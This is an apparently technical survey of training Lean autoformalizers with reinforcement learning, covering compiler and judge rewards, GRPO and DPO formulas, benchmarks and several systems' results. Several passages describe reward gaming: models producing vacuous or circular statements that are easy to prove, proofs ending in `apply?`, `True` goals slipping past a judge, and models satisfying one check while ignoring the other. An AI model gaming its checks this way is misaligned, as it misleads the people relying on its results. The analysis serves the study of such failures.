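# Reinforcement learning of autoformalizers with compiler and consistency rewards

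## The translation task, the two checks and the training method

Autoformalization is the automatic translation of mathematics from ordinary language into a formal language that a computer can check. Most recent work uses Lean, a proof assistant. People write definitions, theorems and proofs in it as code, and the program verifies each step of a proof. Lean's users maintain a shared library, Mathlib, of formal definitions and theorems from across mathematics, so a new statement can refer to prime numbers or continuous functions without defining them. An autoformalizer, or translator, is a language model that takes a problem as a textbook would print it and writes the corresponding Lean statement. Separate models called provers then try to prove the statement.

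Translation by hand is slow, and few people know both the mathematics and the formal language well enough to do it. Since mid-2025 several groups have therefore used reinforcement learning to train language models to translate. The model writes several candidate translations of a problem, a program scores each one, and training makes the model more likely to produce translations like those that scored well. The score usually combines two checks. The Lean compiler tests whether the output is a well-formed Lean statement, and a second language model judges whether it means the same as the original. The method's success depends largely on how well these checks reject bad translations.

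### One theorem, symbol by symbol

If a, b and c are natural numbers and a is positive, then ab divides ac exactly when b divides c. This small fact is in Mathlib, and Jiang, Li and Jamnik (2023), in *Multilingual Mathematical Autoformalization*, use it as a sample pair of formal and informal text. With a new name and no proof, it looks like this in Lean 4, the current version of the language:

```lean
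theorem dvd_cancel {a b c : ℕ} (ha : 0 < a) :
    a * b ∣ a * c ↔ b ∣ c := by sorry
```

The word `theorem` opens the declaration, and `dvd_cancel` is its name. Inside the curly brackets, `a b c : ℕ` declares three variables of type `ℕ`, the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. (The curly brackets let Lean infer the three values when somebody applies the theorem later; they don't affect its meaning.) Next comes the hypothesis `0 < a`, labelled `ha` so that a proof can refer to it. The colon at the end of the first line separates the theorem's assumptions from its conclusion. In the conclusion, `∣` means "divides" and `↔` means "if and only if". The proof goes after `:=`, and `by` marks it as a series of step-by-step commands. The only command here, `sorry`, is a keyword that Lean accepts in place of any proof. It lets the compiler check a statement that hasn't been proved yet, which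 is why translators end their output with it.

### What compiling shows

A statement compiles only if every name in it exists and every expression has a type that fits its place. Language models often break both rules. *ProofNet* (Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, formalized the hypotheses of an algebra exercise correctly but then used a predicate `simple_group`, which did not exist; the library's name for it was `is_simple_group`. *Lean Workbook* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists other recurring errors that the compiler rejects, drawn from translations of contest problems. Its model applied `sqrt` to a real number where Lean required `Real.sqrt`, wrote chained inequalities such as a ≥ b ≥ c, and left out multiplication signs, as in 2a + 3b.

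The compiler has no access to the English text, however, so it cannot check whether the formal statement matches it. Without the hypothesis `(ha : 0 < a)`, the theorem above still compiles but is false, because when a = 0, b = 2 and c = 3, 0 divides 0 but 2 does not divide 3. Ying and colleagues found a subtler fault in problems with cube roots. Their model wrote the exponent as `(1/3)`, which Lean interpreted as whole-number division and rounded down to 0, so the cube root of abc became 1 without any error.

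Two faulty translations in *Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) show that a statement can compile and still be far from the meaning of the original problem. Kimina-Autoformalizer, an earlier translator, produced both from the same problem. A sequence has terms a₁, a₂ and so on, Sₙ is the sum of the first n terms, and 2Sₙ/n + n = 2aₙ + 1 for every n. The task is to prove that the sequence is arithmetic, meaning that each term is the previous one plus a fixed amount d.

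One translation includes `∃ d, ∀ n, a (n + 1) = a n + d` among its hypotheses, which means there is a number d such that adding d to any term gives the next term. This is the statement to be proved, and the translation also has it as its goal. A prover can therefore finish in one step by citing the hypothesis, but this gives no information about the original problem.

The other translation keeps the goal out of the hypotheses but takes the sum Sₙ over `Finset.range n`, which in Mathlib is the set of whole numbers from 0 to n − 1. The sum therefore includes a₀, which is not in the problem, and omits aₙ. The correct set is `Finset.Icc 1 n`, the whole numbers from 1 to n. The error makes the theorem false. For n = 1, 2 and 3, the altered equation gives a₁ = a₀, a₂ = a₀ + 1/2 and a₃ = a₀ + 7/6. The step from a₁ to a₂ is 1/2 and the step from a₂ to a₃ is 2/3, so the sequence is not arithmetic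 and no prover can prove the theorem.

The circular translation also sums over the wrong range. Its hypotheses therefore require the sequence to be arithmetic and to satisfy an equation that no arithmetic sequence satisfies. Because these hypotheses contradict each other, a prover could have derived any conclusion from them. Statements that are trivially true in this way are called vacuous, and they matter for training because they compile and are easy to prove.

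### The consistency judge

The second check looks for differences in meaning between the original problem and the Lean statement, which the compiler cannot detect. Ying and colleagues used back-translation. Their model translated the Lean statement back into English, and a general-purpose language model, Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, compared the two English versions and answered "same" or "different". Later groups have mostly shown the judge the Lean code directly. *FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) first strips out any comments, presumably because a comment that repeats the problem could sway the judge.

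A judge can also give a graded score. In *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization*, Su, Zhang and Lyu (2026) used Google's Gemini Flash 3 to rate outputs from 0 to 1, with a reference formalization (a Lean statement already paired with the problem) as a guide. In one example, S is a set of rational numbers closed under addition and multiplication, and for every rational r exactly one of three things holds: r is in S, −r is in S, or r = 0. The problem is to prove that S consists of the positive rationals. The model's translation compiled, but it changed "exactly one" to "at least one". The set of all rationals meets that weaker condition, so the translated theorem is false. The judge identified the missing condition and gave the translation 0.5. It also wrongly criticized the translation for merging the two closure conditions into one hypothesis, which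 is harmless.

No mechanical check can fully replace this judgment, because one of the two statements being compared is in English. When a reference formalization exists, Lean can try to derive each formal statement from the other, and some groups build a stricter check on that idea. Otherwise, the last resort is human review. In *LEAN-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) formalized 430 exercises from a graduate algebra textbook. They automated most of the preparation and translation, but verifying that the formal and informal versions matched remained the most laborious part and needed careful human oversight.

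### The benchmarks

Eight problem sets recur in this research. The two most common are miniF2F, with 488 problems from high-school exercises and from contests up to the International Mathematical Olympiad, and ProofNet, with 371 exercises from undergraduate textbooks. Azerbayev and colleagues wrote ProofNet's reference formalizations in Lean 3, and later work uses Lean 4 versions. PutnamBench draws on the William Lowell Putnam competition for undergraduates, and Su and colleagues use 672 of its problems. Gaokao-Formal comes from China's college entrance examination. Yu and colleagues, who built it, count 488 problems, but Su and colleagues count 495. FormalMATH-Lite is a smaller selection from FormalMATH, a large collection of olympiad and undergraduate problems. ProverBench mixes contest and textbook problems, and CombiBench contains only combinatorics problems. Huang and colleagues extracted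 uproof's 5,273 proof problems from 14 undergraduate textbooks to test translators on material unlike their training data.

The reason for that last aim is that a good score on miniF2F or ProofNet can partly reflect earlier exposure to the benchmark. Ying and colleagues trained their first model on every pair in both, and many later translators learned from the Lean Workbook data that the group's models produced.

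Scores also depend on the number of attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled outputs succeeds, so pass@1 allows one attempt per problem and pass@128 allows 128. An output may count as a success if it compiles, or only if a judge also approves it, and these two definitions can give very different scores.

### Translators before reinforcement learning

The first translators built on large language models had no special training. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, gave Codex a prompt with a few worked examples and asked for statements in Isabelle, another proof assistant. Codex translated 38 of 150 contest problems (25.3%) perfectly. Even at this stage, plain syntax was a minor part of the problem. Among the failed translations, 20 had a syntax or type error, 46 mismatched a definition or concept, and 26 had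 a missing or inconsistent assumption (one translation could fail in several ways).

Azerbayev and colleagues found that 23.7% of Codex's statements for the harder exercises of ProofNet compiled and 13.4% were correct. When they added to each prompt four Mathlib statements similar to the one Codex had to write, the compile rate nearly doubled to 45.2%, but accuracy rose only to 16.1%. The extra examples helped Codex use the right names much more than they helped it express the right meaning. The gap between compiling and being correct therefore existed before anyone had trained a translator with compiler feedback.

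The next step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on given pairs of informal and formal statements. Such pairs were scarce, so Jiang and colleagues made them by translating formal statements into English. This direction is easier because a formal statement spells out details that English leaves unsaid. Azerbayev and colleagues had found that Codex translated 62.3% of ProofNet correctly from Lean to English, far more than in the other direction. Using GPT-4, Jiang and colleagues produced 332,000 pairs from Mathlib and a large Isabelle archive. After fine-tuning on them, a model wrote statements that needed little or no correction 16–18% of the time, up from zero. *Herald* (2024) used the same method with richer context from Mathlib and produced 580,000 statements. The resulting translator scored 96.7% on miniF2F with 128 attempts per problem, but 23.5% on a graduate textbook.

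Ying and colleagues started from English problems instead and relied on filtering. They collected 327,870 problems from an online contest forum and had their fine-tuned model translate all of them. In the final round 205,079 translations compiled, but the comparison by back-translation rejected nearly three quarters of these, leaving 57,231. Over six rounds, people who knew both Lean and contest mathematics corrected samples of the failures, 341 problems in total, and added them to the training data. A manual check of 95 accepted translations put the accuracy at 93.5%, weighted by topic. That is good for a filter, but the sample is small, and the check doesn't show how many faithful translations the filter rejected. Some errors persisted after training on corrected examples. The model still got integer division right only about half the time.

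By early 2025, generating and filtering the data had become largely automatic. In *ATLAS* (Liu, Bao and colleagues, 2025), a large "teacher" model generated problems from pairs of concepts in Mathlib, and a smaller "student" model translated them. The teacher then repaired translations that failed to compile and checked the meaning of those that did. Ten rounds produced 300,000 pairs of problems and translations, and the student's score on ProofNet rose to 80.59% with eight attempts per problem.

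Kimina-Autoformalizer, the source of the two faulty translations above, went furthest in this direction. *Kimina-Prover Preview* (2025), a report mainly about a prover, describes how it was trained. After supervised fine-tuning, its developers used expert iteration, which means repeatedly sampling outputs from the model, keeping those that pass the checks and fine-tuning the model on them. The checks were the Lean compiler and a judge, the reasoning model QwQ-32B. About 90% of the final translator's outputs compiled and 66% counted as correct, and Yu and colleagues treat it as the state of the art to beat. But the developers also saw it repeat mistakes that the judge could not catch. Expert iteration cannot correct these mistakes, because the model learns from every translation that passes the checks, including the wrong ones.

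### From filter to reward

The Kimina developers had remarked that autoformalization lacked an automatic reward. Huang and colleagues created one by adapting an existing filter, the two-stage test of Lean Workbook. They gave an output a reward of 1 if it passed both checks and 0 otherwise, whereas Yu and colleagues gave one point for each check passed.

The change to reinforcement learning is smaller than it sounds. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes each of these methods as raising or lowering the probability of certain outputs, and the methods differ mainly in where the outputs come from and how much weight each one gets. Supervised fine-tuning gives weight 1 to every example in a fixed set. Fine-tuning on filtered samples gives weight 1 to outputs that pass and 0 to those that fail. Reinforcement learning samples outputs from the current model and can give failures a negative weight, so training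 makes failures less likely as well as making successes more likely.

DeepSeek's researchers introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that most of the reinforcement-learned translators use, in the same paper. For each problem q the current model, written π_old, samples a group of G outputs o₁ to o_G, and the checks give them rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of an output is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

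$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network of similar size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward as its estimate, which saves the memory and computation the second network would need.

If one output in a group of eight passes both checks, the mean reward is 1/8 = 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331. The successful output gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331, about +2.65, and each of the seven failures gets (0 − 0.125)/0.331, about −0.38. With four successes, the advantages are +1 and −1. With seven, each success gets +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. The algorithm therefore reinforces a success more strongly when successes are rarer in the group. This is sensible if the success is real, but an unfaithful statement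 that the judge approved by mistake gets the same advantage as a real success.

When all eight outputs earn the same reward, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Problems that are far too hard for the translator are therefore useless for training, and so are problems it has mastered. Yu and colleagues sampled 14 translations of each candidate problem before training and discarded the problems whose rewards did not vary. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO for solving mathematical problems from researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, filters out groups of outputs with identical rewards during training and samples more until the batch is full.

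The advantages enter the objective that training maximizes:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{G\,T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} L_{i,t}\Big]$$

Each token t of output i contributes the amount

$$L_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Tokens are the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time, and Tᵢ is the number of tokens in output i. The ratio ρ is the probability that the model being trained, with parameters θ, assigns to token t, divided by the probability that π_old assigned to it. It starts at 1 and changes during training. Every token in an output has the same advantage, because the checks score only the finished statement. In the second faulty translation above, the correct parts of the statement would have the same advantage as the wrong summation range.

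The "clip" term limits how far one batch of samples can move the model. When the advantage is positive, the incentive to make an output more likely disappears once ρ exceeds 1 + ε, and when the advantage is negative, the incentive to make it less likely disappears once ρ falls below 1 − ε. With the usual ε of 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the incentive disappears, while the limit for a token at 0.9 is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. DAPO concludes that clipping holds back unusual choices more than habitual ones, and raises the upper ε to 0.28. For a translator, the unusual choice may well be the right one, such as `Finset.Icc 1 n` where the model usually writes `Finset.range n`.

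The last term, D_KL, is an optional penalty on the distance between the model under training and a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. It is zero when the two assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge, and β sets its strength (0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*). Researchers commonly include it to stop a model from over-optimizing an imperfect reward. The DAPO researchers removed it on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. Huang and colleagues also left it out, citing that work among others. But DAPO's reward came from comparing a final answer with a known one, a rule its developers chose because learned reward models are prone to exploitation. A translator's reward rests partly on a language model's opinion, so dropping the penalty removes a safeguard that is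 needed more.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from the 2023 paper of that name, trains on a prepared set of output pairs instead of sampling during training. It raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, and uses a frozen reference model to limit how far the trained model changes. Yu and colleagues apply DPO after GRPO, on pairs of translations of the same problem where a prover proved one and failed to prove the other.

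## Translators rewarded for compiling and for passing a judge

The simplest translators trained with reinforcement learning write the Lean statement without reasoning first. Yu and colleagues released one, Mathesis, in June 2025. Huang and colleagues followed with FormaRL in August, and *NL2Lean* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presented ReLean in November. Each group trained a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters, with rewards based on whether its statements compiled and whether they kept the meaning of the problem. The groups started from very different models and used very different formulas to combine the two checks.

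### Improving a translator that already works

Yu and colleagues, from Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, started with Kimina-Autoformalizer and gave each output one point for compiling and one for passing a judge. The judge compares the mathematical objects, the relations between them and the structure of the problem, and checks for missing conditions. It should reject an output that fails on any of these.

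The group took training problems from Goedel-Pset, a large public collection, and from its own stock of Gaokao problems. It dropped those whose rewards did not vary, then added 8,000 random problems from Lean Workbook, for a total of about 32,000. The group apparently did not filter the added problems, about a quarter of the set, so some of them may have given no signal at the start.

A penalty weight β of 0.04 kept the model close to its starting point, as did training only a small set of extra weights in its attention layers (LoRA). The model was updated just once per round of sampling, so the ratio ρ was exactly 1 at each update and the clip term had no effect.

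A round of DPO on prover results followed, and scores rose at both stages. Each cell gives the percentage of problems with a translation that compiled and passed LeanScorer, the group's own evaluation judge, first with one attempt and then with six.

| Translator | miniF2F | Gaokao-Formal | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 61 / 91 | 21 / 49 | 2 / 10 |
| Mathesis after GRPO | 69 / 95 | 45 / 67 | 9 / 25 |
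| Mathesis after DPO | 79 / 96 | 50 / 71 | 10 / 30 |

In the abstract of the final version, published at ICLR 2026, Yu and colleagues report relative gains over the best earlier system of 45% on Gaokao-Formal and 6% on miniF2F. In percentage points, the gains are 22 and 5, both with six attempts, the same as in the June 2025 version. The final version adds the PutnamBench results and enlarges Gaokao-Formal to 495 problems, which explains why two problem counts are given for that benchmark.

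Mathesis's lead was much smaller in an outside test by Su and colleagues, who ran both translators in the same set-up with a different judge. On Gaokao-Formal, Mathesis scored 49.8% with one attempt and 71.1% with eight, compared with 44.6% and 68.1% for Kimina-Autoformalizer. On PutnamBench, Mathesis scored 43.0% and 69.3%, compared with 36.8% and 65.3%.

On Gaokao-Formal, Mathesis's one-attempt score is almost the same in both tests, but Kimina-Autoformalizer's more than doubles from Yu and colleagues' test to Su and colleagues', mainly because 84.2% of its outputs compiled in the latter, compared with 50% in the former. The prompt may explain this difference. In the June version of their paper, Yu and colleagues list one prompt for Mathesis and Herald and a generic one for all the other models, so Kimina-Autoformalizer apparently received the same instructions as GPT-4o. Three to six points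 is therefore a safer estimate of Mathesis's lead than 22.

Mathesis was also trained on other problems from the same examination, which could have helped it with the exam's style. The group checked the training data for leaked test problems by searching for matching 50-character stretches. It found no near-copies of Gaokao-Formal problems, but 6.4% of miniF2F and 6.2% of PutnamBench had near-copies in Goedel-Pset. This kind of search misses reworded or separately translated problems.

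### Starting from a general model

Huang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a general coding model that could barely translate. They trained it on only 859 problems, the whole of miniF2F and ProofNet, without the reference formalizations. An output earned the all-or-nothing reward only if it compiled and the judge, DeepSeek-V3, ruled that it had exactly the same conditions and conclusion as the original. If the judge's reply contained no clear verdict, the output failed. The model wrote four translations per problem and went through the set three times.

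With one attempt per problem, the FormaRL model's score rose from 4.04% to 26.15% on ProofNet and from 22.5% to 57.6% on miniF2F. It had trained on these problems, so the fairer test is uproof, where its score rose from 2.4% to 9.6%. RAutoformalizer, an earlier translator fine-tuned on 243,000 pairs, scored 6.2% on uproof. With 16 attempts per problem, the FormaRL model scored 33.6% and RAutoformalizer scored 24.4%.

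Huang and colleagues score multiple attempts differently than Yu and colleagues do in their tests of Mathesis. Yu and colleagues count a problem as solved if any output passes both checks. Huang and colleagues send the judge only the first output that compiles, because a judge given many attempts is more likely to approve a wrong one.

Huang and colleagues also applied FormaRL to RAutoformalizer. Its uproof score nearly doubled with one attempt, from 6.2% to 11.9%, but with 16 attempts it rose only from 24.4% to 25.7%. The share of problems with at least one compiling output in 16 attempts fell from 65.2% to 53.4%. Training seems to have made this model produce good translations more often without enabling it to translate many new problems.

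The same recipe would have failed on DeepSeek-Math-7B, the group's other starting model, because only 0.1% of its outputs on uproof passed both checks. GRPO needs groups that contain both a pass and a failure. At that rate, a group of four has about a 0.4% chance of containing both, so about three of the 859 problems would give any signal each time through the data. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the same calculation with its starting scores on miniF2F and ProofNet gives up to about 370 problems, though the true number is lower because successes cluster on the easy problems. Huang and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math once through 1,000 pairs from Lean Workbook. FormaRL then brought its pass rate to 8.6% on uproof and 31.8% on ProofNet.

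### Rewarding resemblance to a reference

Fang and colleagues, from Peking University and Microsoft, did use reference formalizations. They fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B, a general model from Meta, on Herald's 580,000 pairs and then trained it with PPO and a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. Their reward, which contains no yes-or-no judge, is a weighted sum of four signals:

- **Meaning (weight 0.2).** A language model translates the output back into English, and an encoder turns this text and the original problem into vectors. The score is the cosine of the angle between them.
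- **Terms (0.25).** The score is the length of the longest sequence of subexpressions that the output shares with the reference, in the same order, divided by the number of subexpressions in the reference.
- **Edit distance (0.35).** The score falls with each token that one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the reference.
- **Compiling (0.2).** The score is 1 if the output compiles and 0 if it doesn't.

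During training the model does not receive these scores directly. For each signal, Fang and colleagues took pairs of outputs for the same problem, marked the one with the higher score as preferred, and trained a reward model r to predict the preference:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The four reward models' outputs, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, replace the original scores. Accuracy rose more steadily with them than with the original scores, perhaps because a learned score varies smoothly where the compiler gives only 0 or 1. However, the learned scores are less precise. The reward model for compiling picked the right output in about 80% of pairs, while Lean checks whether an output compiles without error.

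ReLean also trains on easy problems first. Its difficulty score is the average of three measures: how much meaning the fine-tuned model's first translation loses, how little text that translation shares with the reference, and how many subexpressions the reference contains. As the formula is written, the first two measures lie between 0 and 1 while the third is a plain count, so the order must depend almost entirely on the number of subexpressions.

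ReLean scored 26.6% on 500 problems from Lean Workbook and 19.2% on ProofNet, up from 14.7% and 9.8% for the fine-tuned model it started from. Herald's own translator scored 22.4% and 14.7%. A model trained on the edit-distance signal alone reached 24.6% on Lean Workbook, so copying the reference more closely could account for most of the gain there. In this respect ReLean is closer to supervised fine-tuning than Mathesis and FormaRL are, and like fine-tuning, it needs a reference for every training problem.

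Edit distance is also a poor guide to meaning. One example from Fang and colleagues is an exercise to show that if U is open and A is closed, then U without A is open and A without U is closed. The fine-tuned model swapped "open" and "closed" in the conclusion, which changes only two tokens but makes the theorem false in general. ReLean put them in the correct order. However, both printed statements use Lean 3 names, such as `is_open` instead of Lean 4's `IsOpen`, so neither would compile in current Lean.

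### How much of the gain is better Lean

A translator's score can rise because more of its outputs compile or because more of the compiling ones are faithful. Dividing the share of outputs that pass both the compiler and the judge by the share that compile separates the two effects. All figures are percentages, measured with one attempt per problem before and after reinforcement learning. The Mathesis rows compare Kimina-Autoformalizer with Mathesis after GRPO, except those marked as a retest, which use Su and colleagues' figures.

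| System and benchmark | Compile | Pass both checks | Faithful among those that compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathesis, Gaokao-Formal | 50 → 88 | 21 → 45 | 42 → 51 |
| Mathesis, Gaokao-Formal (retest) | 84 → 84 | 45 → 50 | 53 → 59 |
| Mathesis, PutnamBench (retest) | 54 → 63 | 37 → 43 | 69 → 68 |
| FormaRL, ProofNet | 7 → 36 | 4 → 26 | 60 → 73 |
| FormaRL, uproof | 4 → 19 | 2 → 10 | 65 → 52 |
| ReLean, Lean Workbook | 16 → 28 | 15 → 27 | 92 → 94 |
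| ReLean, ProofNet | 11 → 23 | 10 → 19 | 88 → 83 |

Most of the improvement is that more outputs compile. On uproof, the number of compiling outputs grew fivefold, while the share of those that were faithful fell. That drop understates what the models learned about meaning, because the additional compiling outputs include statements of harder problems, where errors of meaning are more likely. Still, the clearest gain in faithfulness on problems outside the training set, on Gaokao-Formal, is six points in the retest.

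Huang and colleagues describe a failure that shows why compile rates had so much room to improve. GPT-4o translated an exercise about complex functions with the correct meaning, but the statement did not compile because it used the old Lean 3 names `is_open` and `differentiable_at`. Only about 4% of GPT-4o's outputs on ProofNet compiled. A model with this problem can improve a lot just by learning the current names, and the compiler checks those names perfectly.

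### Three ways to combine the checks

Yu and colleagues add the compiler and judge rewards, while Huang and colleagues reward an output only if it passes both checks. Su and colleagues give 0 to an output that doesn't compile and the judge's score, between 0 and 1, to one that does. How the checks are combined matters because GRPO compares each output only with others in its group.

Suppose a translator writes four outputs for one problem. Output A doesn't compile and has the wrong meaning. Output B has the right meaning but misspells a name from Mathlib, so it doesn't compile. Output C compiles but omits a condition, so a yes-or-no judge rejects it and a graded judge gives it 0.5. Output D is correct. Each cell shows the reward and, in brackets, the advantage.

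| Output | Sum | Both or nothing | Gate, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fails both checks | 0 (−1.41) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.90) |
| B: right meaning, doesn't compile | 1 (0) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.90) |
| C: compiles, omits a condition | 1 (0) | 0 (−0.58) | 0.5 (+0.30) |
| D: correct | 2 (+1.41) | 1 (+1.73) | 1 (+1.51) |

All three formulas favour D. They disagree about C, which only the both-or-nothing rule discourages. On a harder problem the differences grow. Suppose that the translator finds no correct answer and writes a second output like A in place of D:

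| Output | Sum | Both or nothing | Gate, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fails both checks | 0 (−1) | 0 (0) | 0 (−0.58) |
| B: right meaning, doesn't compile | 1 (+1) | 0 (0) | 0 (−0.58) |
| C: compiles, omits a condition | 1 (+1) | 0 (0) | 0.5 (+1.73) |
| A again | 0 (−1) | 0 (0) | 0 (−0.58) |

Under the both-or-nothing rule, the model now learns nothing. The summed reward gives it a training signal, but half of the positive advantage goes to a false translation. Under the graded score, C gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a perfect translation got under the both-or-nothing rule in the first group, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group. C would have got the same advantage with a score of 0.1 instead of 0.5, as long as the other outputs scored 0. Su and colleagues count an output as faithful in their evaluation only if it scores at least 0.7, so in a weak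 group their training reward can reinforce outputs that would fail their evaluation.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) analyses this loss of information for summed rewards in general, but does not study Lean. With two outputs and two yes-or-no checks, the total rewards (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all produce the same advantages, although only the last two pairs include an output that passed both checks. GDPO normalizes the reward for each check separately before adding them. If one output passes neither check, the other gets twice the advantage for passing both as it would for passing only one.

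They also found that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, the model tends to optimize for the easy one, and that changing the weights doesn't reliably help. Their remedy is to give the easy reward only when the output has also earned the hard one. The both-or-nothing rule makes each reward depend on the other, which is useful because the harder check varies by model. Kimina-Autoformalizer's outputs compiled far more often than they were faithful, while the main obstacle for Qwen2.5-Coder was getting its outputs to compile.

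Yu and colleagues defend their plain sum by arguing that GRPO compares outputs within a group, so simple weighting makes no difference. This is true if both checks are scaled by the same factor, but not if their relative weight changes. If the judge's approval were worth three points in the first group above, B's advantage would rise from 0 to +0.63 and C's would fall from 0 to −0.63.

The sum does less harm as a translator improves. In a group with three correct outputs and one like C, C's advantage is −1.73. The sum does its harm on hard problems, which the filter used by Yu and colleagues doesn't remove. The filter keeps any problem whose rewards vary, including one where only some outputs compile and none is correct.

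The two groups' choices of rule seem reversed, given their starting models. Mathesis used the more forgiving rule, though it began from a strong translator that would often have produced a fully correct output to reinforce. FormaRL began from a weak model and used the rule that most often gives no signal. But a forgiving rule is also risky for a weak model, which can earn a point by satisfying one check and ignoring the other. Huang and colleagues saw their model do this when they removed either check. A short warm-up can avoid the problem with little extra training.

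### Rewarding statements that a prover can prove

Two faithful translations of a problem can differ greatly in how hard they are to prove. Yu and colleagues discuss a problem that gives a factory's profit per hour at a constant rate of production and asks for a proof of the formula for its profit on a given quantity. Before the DPO stage, Mathesis expressed the total profit as an integral, and a prover failed in all 32 attempts. After that stage, Mathesis used plain algebra, and the prover succeeded in 28 of 32. In a geometry problem, Mathesis switched from abstract measure theory to the ordinary formula for the area of a triangle, and the prover went from 0 successes to 14.

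To teach this preference, Yu and colleagues sampled several translations of each problem and discarded those that failed the compiler or the judge. They built the DPO pairs from a prover's successes and failures on the rest. In the June version's tests of four provers, with 32 attempts per problem, the DPO stage raised the share of Gaokao-Formal problems that the provers proved by 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points.

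Selecting translations by proof can favor bad ones, because a false translation can be easier to prove than a faithful one, and a vacuous one is the easiest to prove. Suppose that 5% of the translations that reach the prover are vacuous, and that the prover proves 90% of these but only 15% of the faithful ones. (DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a strong prover of the time, proved 15.2% of Gaokao-Formal from the human-written statements.) Then 24% of the proved translations would be vacuous, so vacuous statements would be almost five times as common among the outputs that DPO reinforces as among the translations that reached the prover.

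Mathesis relies mainly on screening statements before they reach the prover. Statements with contradictory hypotheses compile, so screening them out depends on the judge. The group also found and excluded two tricks in its results. Some proofs ended in `apply?`, a command that searches the library for a usable theorem, and passed verification without containing a real argument. Some translations had `True` as their goal, which is provable under any hypotheses, and a few of these passed LeanScorer.

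The group's example of the second trick also has contradictory hypotheses. The problem says that the function f(x) = x − aeˣ has two zeros, which is possible only for some values of a, but the translation assumes zeros for every real a. For a = 1 there are none, because eˣ is always greater than x. The statement would therefore be vacuous even with the correct goal, and discarding goals of `True` would not catch it then. Yu and colleagues do not describe a direct test for this, such as replacing the goal with `False` and running the prover. A proof would show that the hypotheses contradict each other.

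On Gaokao-Formal, all four provers proved more problems from the final Mathesis translations than from the human-written statements, as one would expect if some translations had made the problems too easy. The group's own prover, for example, proved 18.0% of the problems with the translations and 13.7% with the human statements. Yu and colleagues offer two explanations: the human statements spell out details, such as the domains of functions, in a style that provers rarely see in training, and some wrong translations got past LeanScorer. On miniF2F, no prover did better with the Mathesis translations than with the human statements.

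The final version adds two checks for weakened statements. In the first, Lean experts reviewed translations of 100 problems that LeanScorer had accepted, without knowing which translations came from before the DPO stage and which from after. Their instructions were to mark any weakened statement as wrong. On Gaokao-Formal they judged 35 of 50 correct before DPO and 39 after, and on miniF2F 45 and 46. The difference is too small to establish that DPO made the translations more faithful, but a large shift towards vacuous statements would probably have shown up. In the second check, the average proof became slightly longer after DPO, rising from 31.3 steps to 33.4 on Gaokao-Formal, which the group took as a sign that the statements had not become trivial. This is weaker evidence, because the average leaves out problems that the prover could not solve. If DPO made some hard problems provable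 for the first time, their long proofs would raise the average and could hide some very short ones.

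## Translators that reason before writing the formal statement

Mathesis, FormaRL and ReLean write the Lean statement directly, while two other translators from 2025 write out their reasoning first. StepFun-Formalizer (August 2025) plans the translation in English and then writes it once. ReForm (October 2025) drafts, criticizes and revises the translation within one output. StepFun-Formalizer is rewarded when a Lean proof shows that its output is equivalent to a reference, while ReForm's reward depends on the compiler and two judges.

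*StepFun-Formalizer* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares three translations of a word problem, which show what reasoning might add. Victoria needs at least 550 donuts, sold only by the dozen at $7.49 a dozen, and the task is to prove that the least she can pay is $344.54, the price of 46 dozen. Kimina-Autoformalizer, which doesn't reason first, correctly required the number of donuts to be a multiple of 12 and at least 550, but it priced each donut at $7.49. The minimum would then be $4,134.48, so the theorem would be false. The statement also failed to compile because of a type error. Claude 4, a general-purpose reasoning model, got the price right but used a function, `Nat.ceil_div`, that doesn't exist in Lean. StepFun-Formalizer produced a correct statement by letting n be the number of dozens, requiring 12n ≥ 550 and setting the price at 7.49n.

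### Separate data for knowledge and for reasoning

Wu and colleagues concluded that a translator needs both to know Lean and to reason about the problem, and they built a training set for each ability.

To give the model knowledge of Lean, the group took 256,000 problems from the public NuminaMath-1.5 collection, leaving out geometry and combinatorics because existing translators handle them badly. Kimina-Autoformalizer wrote 16 translations of each problem. The group discarded those that didn't compile, sorted the rest into sets of equivalent statements and picked one at random from the largest set. On FormalMATH-Lite, this kind of voting raised Kimina-Autoformalizer's accuracy from 35.1% to 45.9%. DeepSeek-V3 then removed statements that were trivial or had contradictory conditions, which left about 183,000 pairs.

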